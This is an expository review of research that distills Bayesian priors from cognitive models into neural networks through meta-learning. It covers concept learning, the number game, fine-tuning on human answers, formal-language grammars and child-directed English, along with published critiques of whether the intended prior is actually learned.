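Psychologists have described many human biases as Bayesian models, which can generate practice tasks for a network. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) did this in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, using a model of how people learn categories such as "red and striped". Their network generalized from a few examples much as people do, except on kinds of rules that were rare in its training tasks. Lake and colleagues later added a second stage, fine-tuning on people's answers, because human judgments differ systematically from Bayesian models' predictions.

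### A grammar that generates concepts

Marinescu and colleagues started from Rational Rules, a 2008 model that treats a concept as a rule about two-valued features, such as "red and striped, or small". A probabilistic grammar generates each rule by sampling a condition, then whether to add another with "and", and then whether to add an alternative with "or".

Suppose there are four features with two values each, which gives eight possible conditions. Suppose also that a coin flip decides each choice to continue or stop. The rule "red" takes one condition and two decisions to stop, so its probability is 1/8 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/32. The rule "red and striped", in that order, has probability 1/8 × 1/2 × 1/8 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/512. Each extra condition makes a rule 16 times less likely, so the grammar favors short rules. Rational Rules draws new probabilities of continuing or stopping for every concept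 instead of fixing them at one half.

Marinescu and colleagues sampled 10,000 concepts. For each, they sampled up to 20 examples from the 16 possible objects and labeled them by the rule, flipping each label with probability e^(−b)/(1 + e^(−b)), which is 27 percent at b = 1 and 0.1 percent at b = 7. They then used MAML to set the starting weights of a small network.

They compared the network's answers with people's in several published experiments. In one, people learned to sort nine objects into two categories, then classified those and seven new ones. Across the 16 objects, R² between the network's answers and people's was 0.95, close to the 0.98 for Rational Rules itself. The network also reproduced the usual order of difficulty for Shepard's six types of rule, except that Type 2 became harder than Type 3 when many labels were wrong.

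The same network with random starting weights had an R² of 0 in the sorting experiment. It gave every object a probability of 0.52, so it had hardly begun to learn and was a weak baseline. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, ran a fairer comparison on similar concepts. They gave ordinary networks 200 training steps on each concept and meta-learned networks only one. With five examples, the ordinary networks reached 64 to 73 percent accuracy and the meta-learned ones 82 to 86 percent. With 15 examples, the ordinary networks reached 86 to 91 percent and the meta-learned ones about 96 percent. Meta-learning therefore helped, but much less than the contrast between 0 and 0.95 suggests, and the benefit shrank with more examples. Meta-learning also nearly erased the differences among four network designs.

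### Where the distilled prior fails

In another experiment, an object belonged to category A if its third and fourth features matched. The grammar needs four conditions to express this rule, so the rule has a low prior probability. When labels were almost free of noise, R² with people's answers was 0.95 for Rational Rules but only 0.56 for the network.

The figure of 0.56 overstates how well the network matched people. It classified the eight training objects almost perfectly, but on all eight new objects it favored the opposite category from people. For example, people put the object whose features were all 0 in category A 66 percent of the time, while the network gave category A a probability of 14 percent. The network may have relied on the first two features, each of which gives the right category for six of the eight training objects. Marinescu and colleagues think it failed because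 it had too little practice with such concepts, which have a low prior probability and so rarely appear among the samples.

A distilled prior can do harm on tasks farther from the training tasks. Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained networks to learn remainders after division by the numbers 1 to 20, then tested them on division by 21 to 40. The networks' average squared errors were above 50, compared with less than 0.3 for division by 1 to 20. In every comparison, an ordinary network did better after ten training steps.

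### Two stages and the number game

Lake and colleagues call their method Bayesian distillation with Behavioral Tuning. The network, a transformer with 30 million weights, uses in-context meta-learning. In the first stage, it trains on synthetic episodes from a Bayesian model. In the second, it trains on people's answers to similar questions, and the researchers keep the weights that best predict a separate validation set. The second stage can change which rules the network favors, and can also lead it to give answers that no Bayesian model with those rules would give.

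The simplest of their four studies uses the number game, a well-known test of Bayesian models. A hidden computer program produces numbers from 1 to 100. After seeing a few, people say whether the program is likely to produce others, such as 20 or 53. The Bayesian model covers 5,084 possible rules, including "evens", "multiples of 8", "ending in 8" and every interval. It assumes that the program picks at random from the numbers that fit its rule.

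This assumption favors narrow rules. For example, there are 12 multiples of 8 up to 100, so the rule "multiples of 8" produces the numbers 8, 80 and 48 in that order with probability (1/12)³. The probability is (1/25)³ for multiples of 4 and (1/50)³ for even numbers. If these were the only rules, and initially equally likely, their posterior probabilities would be 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01. The full model also gives "multiples of 8" a probability of 0.89. It rules out "ending in 8" because 80 doesn't end in 8.

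People are less strict, and their answers also fit "evens" and "ending in 8", as if one exception didn't matter. After fine-tuning, the network's answers resembled a mixture of "multiples of 8" (0.26), "ending in 8" (0.24), "evens" (0.17) and weaker influences. It still missed people's tendency to accept all the numbers in the 80s. With 66 and 78 as the examples, the Bayesian model gave "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "evens" only 0.05, while "evens" had a weight of 0.46 in the fine-tuned network's answers.

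### Why forward samples are enough

To produce a synthetic episode for the number game, the researchers' program does three things:

1. It draws a rule from the prior, such as "multiples of 8".
2. It draws a few numbers that fit the rule, such as 8, 80 and 48.
3. It draws another number, such as 28, and labels it "yes" or "no" according to the rule.

The network is trained to predict the label from the numbers. The program assigns the label using a rule it already has, so labeling takes no inference. Computing each rule's probability from the numbers would require scoring every rule that could have produced them. Training avoids this because, among episodes with the same numbers, the labels already occur in the proportions that the posterior predicts, as derived in the first section. Müller and colleagues point out that standard approximations, by contrast, need a formula for the probability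 of a hypothesis, at least up to a constant.

There are about 162,000 possible sets of three different numbers, so most can't have appeared in the 100,000 training episodes, and the network had to generalize from similar sets. On 51 sets held out from fine-tuning, the distilled network's predictions correlated at 0.997 with the Bayesian model's.

### What fine-tuning added in the number game

The human answers covered 255 sets of numbers. Lake and colleagues used 178 for fine-tuning, 26 for validation and the other 51 for the final test. They also refitted the Bayesian model itself to the same human answers, which is possible here only because the model is unusually simple. This table compares each model's predictions with the proportion of people who said "yes":

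| Model | Correlation with people | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bayesian model | 0.66 | 0.302 |
| Bayesian model, refitted prior | 0.67 | 0.301 |
| Bayesian model, refitted prior and rules | 0.78 | 0.166 |
| Network, distillation only | 0.65 | 0.307 |
| Network, fine-tuning only | 0.54 | 0.221 |
| Network, both stages | 0.81 | 0.153 |

Refitting the prior hardly helped, which suggests that people aren't just applying the same strict rules with different preferences. The large improvement came when the researchers also let numbers satisfy each rule to varying degrees. This version of the Bayesian model achieved about four fifths of the two-stage network's gain in log-likelihood. Most of the gain in this study therefore came from loosening the rules and fitting them to people, and a smaller part came from using a network.

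The network without distillation had the lowest correlation but a smaller typical error than the original Bayesian model. It may have learned how often people say "yes" in general without learning much about which numbers go together.

### The other three studies

Lake and colleagues used the same network design for three more kinds of learning. The table gives the log-likelihood of held-out human answers, where a score closer to zero is better. Scores can't be compared across rows because the studies collected different numbers of answers.

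| Study | Synthetic episodes | Bayesian model | Distillation only | Fine-tuning only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number game | 100,000 | −31,332.6 | −31,435.7 | −31,465.2 | −28,157.9 |
| Logical concepts | 200,000 | −79,023.3 | −77,249.9 | −106,926.3 | −69,423.8 |
| Shepard's types | 1,000,000 | −5,554.4 | −5,601.1 | −5,924.7 | −5,260.8 |
| Invented instructions | 100,000 | – | −466.4 | −1,653.6 | −343.6 |

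In the logical study, people saw 25 sets of one to five shapes. For each set, they guessed which shapes were "wudsy" and learned the answers before seeing the next. Some of the 108 rules concerned single objects ("blue or a circle"), and others depended on the whole set ("the largest blue object"). Computing the posterior takes a lot of computing power here. Ellis (2023) reports in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* that a standard Bayesian program took about a billion search steps on this task.

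Fine-tuning shifted the network toward simpler rules. For example, when the correct rule was "the only blue or green object", both people and the fine-tuned network leaned toward accepting any blue or green object. The size of the improvement depends on the measure. The log-likelihood rose by 7,826 points, but the correlation with people's answers over the last eight sets rose only from 0.87 to 0.88.

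The study of Shepard's types used answers from 48 younger and 48 older adults. The distilled network could not distinguish the first block of trials from the last, so during fine-tuning it also learned a list of numbers for each age group and each block. These numbers let it reproduce the rise in accuracy with practice.

The fourth study returned to the instruction task of Lake and Baroni, who had written human-like errors into the training targets by hand. Lake and colleagues instead fine-tuned the network on answers from 166 new participants, who had learned eight other sets of rules. It scored −343.6, slightly better than the −349.2 of the best hand-designed version, but it still made errors in different proportions from people. One-to-one answers made up 44.4 percent of the network's errors, nearly twice the human share. On instructions with the swapping word, order-preserving answers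 made up 7.0 percent of its errors, less than a third of the human share.

### Predicting people and being right

On the logical concepts, the distilled network and the fine-tuned one both got 69 percent of the answers right, although the fine-tuned one predicted people's answers much better. Suppose the rule is "the largest blue object" and 40 percent of people wrongly accept a smaller blue one. A network that gives "yes" a probability of 0.01 has an average loss of 1.85 on people's answers, and one that gives it 0.40 has a loss of 0.67. Both give "no" the higher probability, so both are correct when scored on their more probable answer. The second models people better because it also predicts how many of them will be wrong.

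People averaged 78 percent in this experiment, so the network that predicted them best was less accurate than they were. On Shepard's types, the fine-tuned network was more accurate than people. It simulated 86.9 percent accuracy for younger adults and 77.7 percent for older ones, compared with actual figures of 78.6 and 65.9 percent.

The conflict between being accurate and matching people is sharper when a model is trained directly for correct answers. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma, a language model with about seven billion weights, on the same logical task. The copy trained on correct labels was 92.7 percent accurate but explained 57.6 percent of the variance in people's answers. The copy trained on human answers was less accurate but explained 84.8 percent. Ellis found the same trade-off in a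 Bayesian model. Adjusting its prior for accuracy raised its performance slightly above people's but made it a worse match to them.

The standard Bayesian model of this task is also too accurate to match human performance. For rules that depend on the whole set, Loo and colleagues report that it labeled 88 percent of the last quarter of objects correctly, compared with 79 percent for people.

Which network is better therefore depends on its purpose. Tuning on human answers is necessary for predicting the mistakes a person would make while learning a rule, but if the network has to find the correct rule itself, those answers may add nothing, as in the logical study, or may teach it mistakes. This choice doesn't arise in the number game because, as Ellis notes, there is no correct answer to whether 30 belongs with 60, so human judgment is the only standard.

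### New concepts and a separate experiment

Most of the logical test paired new sequences of objects with rules that had already appeared in fine-tuning. To check whether the network had learned something more general, Lake and colleagues looked separately at 11 rules missing from the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning improved the log-likelihood on these rules in all five training runs, by 482 to 618 points. That is 6 to 8 percent of the distilled network's score, compared with 10 percent on the full test. However, the 11 rules also appeared in the validation set used to decide when to stop, so they were not fully held out.

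A stronger test used two separate experiments on Shepard's types, published six years apart. Lake and colleagues fine-tuned a distilled network on the earlier experiment, which had different instructions and a different presentation, and then predicted held-out participants in the later one. This network scored −5,331.1 (higher is better), compared with −5,298.7 for one fine-tuned on the later experiment and −5,565.7 for the distilled network without any human answers. Fine-tuning on the earlier experiment thus produced about 88 percent of the improvement gained by fine-tuning on the later one. A network fine-tuned on human answers without distillation scored −5,926.5, so the Bayesian stage improved predictions beyond what human answers alone achieved. Both experiments used the same classic task, however, so the result doesn't show that what the network learned would transfer to a different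 task.

### The cost of needing a Bayesian model first

The method reduces the amount of human data needed. For the instruction task, Lake and colleagues paid 226 people $10 each and excluded 60 of them. But researchers must first write a Bayesian model whose rules come reasonably close to the ones people use, and decide how much noise to include. In informal experiments, Lake and colleagues got better results from broad priors and little noise. The best earlier model of the logical task treated about half of the labels as random, but they removed the noise and had the network learn the exceptions from the human answers.

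The network made sensible predictions about "the largest blue object" even though no equivalent rule appeared in the 200,000 logical episodes. Missing building blocks are harder to overcome than a missing rule. Ellis tested people on two new concepts, shapes with the most common color in the set and shapes with the least common. People learned both within about three sets, but the standard Bayesian program couldn't express either concept with any combination of its 28 building blocks, which were chosen for the original experiment.

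Ellis avoided writing a list of rules by having a language model propose rules in English. Another language model translated each proposal into code, and Ellis weighted the proposals using Bayes' rule with a prior fitted to human answers. With 100 proposals per set, the method explained 81 percent of the variance in people's answers to the original concepts. It also predicted that people would learn both color concepts quickly.

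Loo and colleagues didn't use a Bayesian model. Their fine-tuned Gemma predicted people's answers to 20 unfamiliar rules as accurately as a version trained on those rules, but the 20 rules shared logical parts with the original training rules. On the two color concepts, fine-tuning on the original rules made almost no difference, and adding the "least common color" rule raised R² for "most common color" only from 0 to 0.22. The approach also gives up control over the prior. Gemma learned from a vast collection of text before it saw any shapes, so it's hard to tell where each of its biases came from. Lake and colleagues, by contrast, chose every synthetic episode their network trained on, and can compare the network before and after it sees human answers.

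With enough human data, the first stage may improve predictions very little. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, tested an earlier version of the two-stage method on choices between gambles. They pretrained a network on the predictions of a psychological model, which was not Bayesian, and then fine-tuned it on subsets of more than 240,000 human choices. With 1 percent of the training problems, about 100 gambles, the average squared error was 0.016 with pretraining and 0.039 without it. With all the training problems, the error was 0.00945 with pretraining and 0.00947 without it. Few psychological experiments are that large, and Bourgin and colleagues note that researchers usually develop psychological models from a few hundred data points or fewer.

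## Distilling a prior over grammars into a language network

The Bayesian models in the previous section describe how people learn categories of numbers or shapes. Learning a grammar is harder, because the learner must generalize from a limited number of sentences to an unlimited number of others. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; final version in *Nature Communications*, 2025), McCoy and Griffiths distilled a prior over simple grammars into a network that predicts the next word. Their network learned artificial languages from about a tenth as many examples as an ordinary network needed. On English, its average advantage was tiny, but it did better on sentences that repeat one construction several times.

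### A Bayesian learner that builds programs

The prior builds on a Bayesian learner from *One model for the learning of language* by Yang and Piantadosi (2022). The learner acquires formal languages, which are sets of symbol strings that follow an exact rule. One formal language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. If A stands for a preposition and B for a noun phrase, this is the pattern of "under the vase on the table in the library". Another contains every string of one or more A's followed by the same number of B's, such as AB, AABB and AAABBB. This resembles English, where every "if" needs its own "then".

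Each of the learner's hypotheses is a small program that generates strings. The programs are built from basic operations (primitives), such as joining two strings, flipping a weighted coin or running the same program again. From examples of the language whose strings are n A's followed by n B's, the learner found a program that writes an A and a B, then flips a coin to decide whether to put another pair between them.

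A probabilistic grammar supplies the prior, as in the Rational Rules model, so each extra primitive makes a program less probable. McCoy and Griffiths illustrate the idea in their own notation with

concat(A, plus(C), or(F, B)).

Here "concat" joins its parts in order, "plus" means one or more copies, and "or" picks one of two options. The strings in this language are ACF, ACB, ACCF, ACCB and so on. Its description has seven parts (three operations and four letters). It therefore has a lower prior probability than the language of C, CC, CCC and so on, whose description, plus(C), has only two parts.

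The learner weighs this preference for short descriptions against how well each program explains the data. Suppose it sees AB, AABB and AB. A program that lists only AB and AABB, with equal chances, produces these three strings with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. A program that generates n A's followed by n B's, stopping after each pair with probability 1/2, produces them with probability 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/16. The list makes the data twice as probable, but if its longer description makes it 16 times less probable than the general rule before any data are seen, the rule is eight times more probable afterward.

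This preference can lead the learner to infer an infinite language from a few strings. Yang and Piantadosi found that the learner acquired the infinite language A, AA, AAA, … more easily than the language that stops at AAA, because the infinite one has a shorter description.

Yang and Piantadosi tested the learner on 74 formal languages, including 56 simple ones that McCoy and Griffiths later reused. It learned most of them, often from fewer than ten strings. It had trouble with the language of all strings that contain equal numbers of A's, B's and C's in any order, which is hard to express with the available primitives. The learner also has to search through a vast number of programs, and they did not know how to extend it to a vocabulary of thousands of words.

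### Making the prior suitable for sampling

McCoy and Griffiths could not sample practice languages directly from this prior. When they drew 10,000 languages from it, 94.4 percent contained only one string, and 98.7 percent had no string longer than one symbol. The Bayesian learner can discard such trivial languages as soon as it sees data, but a meta-learning network learns from the samples, so nearly all of its practice would have been wasted.

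They therefore chose different primitives, mostly from regular expressions, a standard notation for patterns in text. Regular expressions can't describe some patterns that matter in language, such as n A's followed by n B's, so they made two additions.

One was a more flexible form of recursion, which here means repeating a unit any number of times. plus(AB, 0, 0.5) inserts each new AB at the start of the string, giving AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. plus(AB, 1, 0.5) inserts it after the first symbol, giving AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on. The last number is the probability of adding another AB, so in the second case AB has a probability of 0.5, AABB 0.25 and AAABBB 0.125.

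The other addition, synchrony, makes separate parts of a string depend on each other. In one of the paper's examples, every string has CC in the middle, and the part after CC is the part before it with each A changed to B and each B changed to D. The string AABACCBBDB follows this rule because AABA becomes BBDB. Synchrony can also require an exact copy, as in ACCDACCD.

### An earlier experiment with syllables

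Three years earlier, McCoy, Grant and colleagues (2020) had tried a simpler version of the method in *Universal linguistic inductive biases via meta-learning*. They used a theory in which all languages share a few constraints on syllables but rank them differently. One constraint is against ending a syllable in a consonant, and others are against inserting or deleting sounds. Depending on the ranking, "kep" might stay unchanged in one language, become "ke" in another and "ke.pa" in a third.

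They meta-trained a network on 20,000 artificial languages of this kind, with 100 examples of each. On 1,000 new languages, the network reached an average accuracy of 98.8 percent after 100 examples. The same network with random starting weights reached 6.5 percent.

To check whether the network had acquired the intended bias, McCoy and colleagues also gave it languages with reversed constraints, such as one that favors syllables ending in a consonant. The network needed 5.6 times as many examples to learn these as to learn languages with the original constraints. For the network with random starting weights, the ratio was only 1.2. Meta-learning had therefore biased the network toward the original constraints, rather than only making it learn faster in general. The prior in this experiment was a hand-made list of options for syllables, whereas the later prior covers an open-ended range of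 grammars.

### How MAML finds the starting weights

Both experiments used MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). In the later experiment, the student was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network with a built-in memory. It reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next. McCoy and Griffiths gave it random starting weights and repeated these steps:

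1. Sample a language from the prior, then sample training strings and 1,000 test strings from that language.
2. Copy the network.
3. Train the copy in the ordinary way on 10 to 200 training strings, in batches of ten.
4. Measure the copy's errors on the test strings after each batch.
5. Adjust the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would learn this language better, then discard the old copy.

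They did this for 25,000 languages, one episode each. After every 100 episodes, they tested the network on 500 other languages and kept the version that did best.

If the copy takes only one training step, the two updates are

θ′ = θ − α ∇L_train(θ)

θ ← θ − β ∇L_test(θ′).

Here θ is the list of starting weights, θ′ is the copy's weights after training, and α and β set the step sizes. The gradient in the second line is taken with respect to θ, so it measures how a small change in the starting weights would affect the copy's errors after training. Computing it exactly requires differentiating through the training step, which Finn and colleagues describe as "a gradient through a gradient".

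A toy case with one weight shows how this differs from ordinary training on a mixture of tasks. Suppose a steep task has the loss 0.9θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and a shallow task has the loss 0.1(θ − 10)², which is lowest at θ = 10. A network trained on both together settles at θ = 1, where the sum of the losses is lowest. If it then takes one training step on the shallow task alone, with α = 0.5, it reaches only θ = 1.9.

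MAML would set the initial weight to θ = 9. One step on the steep task takes the weight from 9 to 0.9, and the shallow task already starts close to its solution. After one step on each task, the two losses add up to 0.81, compared with 6.57 from a start at θ = 1. MAML trades some performance before training for faster learning.

McCoy and Griffiths found a similar difference in practice. When they pretrained the LSTM on strings from all 25,000 languages mixed together, it did much worse than the version they trained with MAML.

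### Learning 56 formal languages

They tested the network on the 56 simple languages from Yang and Piantadosi, none of which had appeared in meta-training. For each language, they trained the network on between 1 and 10,000 strings. The comparison network had the same design and trained on the same strings but started from random weights.

The score, known as the F-score, combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the network's 25 most probable strings that belong to the language, and recall is the share of the language's 25 most probable strings that the network produces. The formula is

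F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If 20 of the network's top 25 strings are valid and the network produces all 25 of the language's top strings, precision is 0.8, recall is 1 and the F-score is 0.89.

On average, the distilled network needed only slightly more examples than the Bayesian learner to reach a given score. The standard network needed about ten times as many as the Bayesian learner. The two networks differed only in their starting weights, so meta-training must account for the difference in how many examples they needed.

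The distilled network was also faster. In the published version of the study, it took at most five minutes to learn a language (2.5 minutes in the preprint), while the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days. But the seven-day figure covers 15 amounts of data. Yang and Piantadosi fixed the search time for each language in advance and divided it evenly among these amounts, so each got about 11 hours. The network's time excludes meta-training, which happens once and serves every later language.

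The network and the Bayesian learner used different primitives, because Yang and Piantadosi's program did worse with the network's primitives. McCoy and Griffiths chose the better version of each system to make the comparison fair. Both systems learn well, but their similar scores don't show that they have the same prior.

In *Another model not for the learning of language*, Kodner, Caplan and Yang object that a grammar could get a perfect F-score while handling every string outside the top 25 wrongly. To show the problem, they scored a trigram model, which predicts each symbol from only the two before it, on another set of languages that Yang and Piantadosi had used. It got high F-scores on several of them and sometimes beat the Bayesian learner, even though linguists have long considered such models inadequate for human language.

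In most of these formal languages, short strings are the most probable, so the top 25 are a poor test of whether a learner can handle long ones. Two later papers have questioned whether the network acquired a Bayesian prior at all: *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) and *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026).

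### Learning English from speech to children

The network can learn from a large body of English, which the Bayesian learner is too slow to do. McCoy and Griffiths trained the network on 8.6 million words (8.5 million in the preprint) that English-speaking parents had said to their children. That is slightly fewer than 10 million, the low end of Griffiths and colleagues' estimate of how many words a person learns language from.

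Meta-training had used only ten different symbols, but the English text contained about 17,000 different words. The researchers therefore replaced the layers that read and produce symbols with randomly initialized layers sized for the English vocabulary. Only the layers between them kept their meta-trained weights, so any advantage on English had to come from what those layers had learned about processing sequences in general.

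They measured performance by perplexity. If a network assigns probability P to a text of N words, its perplexity is P^(−1/N). A perplexity of 20 means the network is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words at each step.

The distilled network had a perplexity of 19.66 in the published version (19.67 in the preprint), compared with 19.75 for the standard one. This difference of less than half a percent was highly consistent across 40 training runs of each network, so it probably isn't due to chance, but it is too small to matter in practice for predicting English text. For comparison, a good model that counts sequences of up to five words scored 24.4.

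McCoy and Griffiths expected a small average gain. An inductive bias matters when the data are consistent with more than one answer, and the test sentences came from the same kind of conversation as the millions of words in the training set. The training data therefore already contain most of what a network needs to predict those sentences.

If this explanation is right, the bias should help more when data are scarce. The researchers tested this by varying the amount of training text and the size of the network. In the 2023 preprint, the largest gain came from a small network with 64 hidden units trained on one thirty-second of the text, or about 270,000 words. Distillation lowered its perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. A network with 1,024 hidden units trained on half of the text improved from 23.4 to 22.7.

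But distillation did not always help more as the data decreased. It gave little benefit to large networks trained on very little text, or to small networks trained on a lot. McCoy and Griffiths suggest that a network needs a certain amount of English to adapt the weights it learned from ten-symbol languages, and that a larger network needs more because it has more weights to adapt. They also suggest that a small network with plenty of text no longer needs the bias. They did not test these conjectures separately.

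The gains when training on less text are the best evidence that the bias helps with English, but even with the largest gain, the small network's perplexity remains far above 20. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a comment on the published article, argues that the English simulations do not support the claim of rapid learning.

### Testing grammar directly

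Average perplexity can also hide differences in grammar, because the constructions that interest linguists are rare in ordinary conversation. For example, English speakers know that "Who will the judge and the spy visit?" is grammatical and that "Who will the judge visit the spy and?" is not, though they seldom hear anything that would teach them this.

McCoy and Griffiths tested the networks' knowledge of grammar with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A network is correct if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. The distilled network did slightly better than the standard one on all four sets of pairs. It did much better on some constructions and worse on others, with no clear pattern except for recursion.

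The recursion tests compared sentences such as these:

- The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen **is blue**.
- The book was on the chair in the room by the kitchen **is blue**.

The words "is blue" complete only the first sentence, because the second already has its verb. To do well, a network must read three phrases about location and still remember whether a verb has appeared. The distilled and standard networks did about equally well with one such phrase. As the number of phrases grew, the distilled network was more accurate than the standard one in most of the 12 tests, which also covered constructions such as "my cousin's friend's sister's neighbor".

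The advantage on recursion items is expected, since recursion was one of the prior's primitives, and it accounts for much of the overall advantage. Two of the four sets of pairs included recursion items. According to the preprint, when these were removed from one set, the distilled network scored 73.3 percent and the standard network 73.2 percent. In the other set, which used implausible sentences, they scored 72.1 and 71.2 percent. The network therefore seems to have learned from the prior something fairly specific about repeated structure and little about the rest of English grammar.

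Synchrony also affected how the network handled repetition. English sentences rarely contain two copies of the same string, but parents often repeat themselves, and 2.8 percent of the sentences in the text the preprint used were identical to the one before. People also show priming, meaning they expect sentences like those they have just heard. To test for this, the researchers compared a network's perplexity on a sentence alone with its perplexity on the same sentence immediately after a copy. The copy helped the distilled network more than the standard one in all four conditions, which varied the length and plausibility of the sentences. The test did not cover priming between sentences that share a structure but no words, which also occurs in humans.

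### Removing parts of the prior

McCoy and Griffiths propose the method as a way to compare theories of children's inductive biases. A researcher would distill a different theory into each of several networks, then train them all on the same speech. McCoy and Griffiths don't claim that children acquire their biases through meta-learning. Their practice languages all come from a single 21-kilobyte program, so a researcher can remove one mechanism from it and see what changes.

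The published article reports ablations that remove recursion or synchrony from the prior. If each mechanism creates the bias its name suggests, a network trained without recursion in the prior should do worse on languages with strings such as AB, ABAB and ABABAB, and one trained without synchrony should do worse on languages that contain copies. The results on formal languages matched these predictions.

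On English, the ablation results only partly matched expectations, which weakens the claim that the improvements in recursion and priming came from the primitives meant to produce them. Practice with any structured sequences might, for example, teach a network to hold information in memory for longer, which would help with long sentences whether or not the practice languages included recursion. The comparison between the distilled and standard networks does show that meta-training caused the improvements.

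MAML can in principle adjust the starting weights of any network that learns by gradient descent, but the network's architecture affects which priors it can take on. McCoy and Griffiths found that distillation worked less well on transformers, the design behind current large language models, than on LSTMs. They think this is because LSTMs are better at some of the operations that formal languages require. For instance, an LSTM can count A's by adding to a number in its memory as it reads, while a transformer has no memory that it updates in this way. Other researchers have instead given transformers ordinary pretraining on formal languages.

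## Whether meta-training gives a network the intended prior

Meta-training clearly gave the network in the grammar experiment an inductive bias. It's less clear that this bias is the prior McCoy and Griffiths wrote down, which favors grammars with short descriptions. Training on thousands of artificial languages could have helped the network in another way, for example by teaching it to count, which many of the test languages require.

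McCoy and Griffiths acknowledge that the distilled biases could be useful without matching the Bayesian model, and they ran their ablations to test whether they matched it. On eight test languages that need recursion but not synchrony, the networks meta-trained without recursion needed many more examples than the others. On eight languages that need both, the two ablated versions did about equally well, and both did much worse than networks meta-trained with every primitive. None of the available test languages needed synchrony but not recursion.

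The choice of practice languages therefore affects which languages the network learns easily. But the ablations removed whole primitives, whereas a preference for short descriptions depends on how probable simple grammars are relative to complex ones.

### Simple grammars, complex grammars and a single language

*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* reports an experiment that did change these probabilities. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz generated 5,000 formal languages with description lengths spread evenly from 0 to 100 bits. One of the shortest descriptions produces 0, 00, 000 and so on, while one of the longest produces strings such as 602 and 616024. The researchers drew simple grammars more often for some networks and complex grammars more often for others.

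If meta-training gives a network the prior from which the languages are drawn, a prior that favors complex descriptions should hurt its learning. For example, a learner with this prior may treat A, AA and AAA as a complete list instead of inferring "any number of A's".

The researchers also meta-trained networks on each of nine languages separately, including A, AA, AAA, …; AB, AABB, AAABBB, …; and ABC, AABBCC, AAABBBCCC, …. The symbols changed in every episode, so AABB might appear as CCDD. Each copy of the network trained on strings with lengths from 1 to 10, and the researchers measured its errors on lengths from 11 to 20. This training set would be a very poor prior over languages because it puts all the probability on one language.

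After meta-training, every network learned each of the nine languages from 1, 10 or 100 strings. The researchers then checked its predictions symbol by symbol. Their score combines P, the probability the network gives to all valid next symbols together, with B, the share of valid symbols that are each more probable than all the invalid ones combined:

F = 2PB / (P + B).

In the language AB, AABB, …, a string that starts with AA can continue with either A or B. A network that gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.4 and the end of the string 0.1 has a score P of 0.9 and a score B of 1, so F is 0.95. If the probabilities are instead 0.95, 0.02 and 0.03, P rises to 0.97 but the score B falls to 0.5, and F falls to 0.66.

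Networks trained mostly on simple grammars did no better than those trained mostly on complex ones, though both did much better than networks with random starting weights. Training on a single language such as ABC, AABBCC, … helped as much as training on the 5,000 languages, even when the researchers left out tests on that language. Training on a single language that needs no counter or similar memory, such as A, AA, AAA, …, gave no consistent benefit.

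The researchers then repeated the meta-training with GRUs, recurrent networks similar to LSTMs, and found that the GRUs gained nothing from it. Earlier work had found that LSTMs can learn to count in a way that GRUs cannot. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz conclude that meta-training installs mechanisms such as counters, which the network can use when it learns a new language.

The single-language result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network needs a broad, carefully weighted set of languages. The comparison of simple and complex grammars is weaker evidence. The researchers note that the "complex" training sets favored medium complexity, because no description exceeded 100 bits. Data can also override an unsuitable prior, so a difference might appear only when the networks have seen very few strings. The researchers also used an approximation to MAML that needs less computation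 but ignores how the starting weights affect the gradients during training on each language, and this may have changed what the networks learned.

The evidence for counters is also indirect, because the researchers did not look for counters inside the networks. Their main comparisons used strings of length ten or less, which a network can handle with a fixed set of internal states and no general counter. The GRUs may therefore have failed for some other reason, such as being harder to meta-train.

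### Whether "primitive" and "mechanism" mean the same thing

A primitive is an operation in the programs that define the Bayesian model's languages, and a mechanism is a computation that a network's weights carry out. Adding a counting primitive to the Bayesian model gives counting languages shorter descriptions and therefore higher prior probabilities, which makes them easier to learn. Adding a counter to a network's starting weights also makes those languages easier to learn. Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, likewise observe that choosing a learner's primitives is one way to constrain its hypotheses.

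Because of this overlap, the ablations can't settle the dispute. Removing recursion takes a primitive out of the prior, but it also removes the practice that would have built a mechanism for repetition, so both accounts predict that the network will have trouble with recursive languages.

However, a short description doesn't always correspond to a simple mechanism. In McCoy and Griffiths's notation, the descriptions of the languages AB, ABAB, ABABAB, … and AB, AABB, AAABBB, … differ by only one digit. But a network can produce the first language by remembering only the previous symbol, whereas the second requires it to match the number of B's to the number of A's. Training on the first language alone doesn't require a network to develop a counter.

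A prior also ranks languages that use the same operations. The grammar prior gives a language with two parts in its description a higher probability than one with seven. A network could have every mechanism needed for both languages without having that ranking, so evidence that it has counters doesn't show that it is biased toward short descriptions.

### What happens when training continues

Well and colleagues object that a Bayesian prior is normally part of what a learner optimizes. Yang and Piantadosi's learner, for example, penalizes a list of memorized strings for its long description, even if the list fits the data better than a general rule does.

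McCoy and Griffiths's network has no such penalty when it learns a new language. It starts from favorable weights, then minimizes the ordinary prediction loss, which rewards memorizing the training strings. If only the starting weights protect against memorization, that protection should wear off as training continues.

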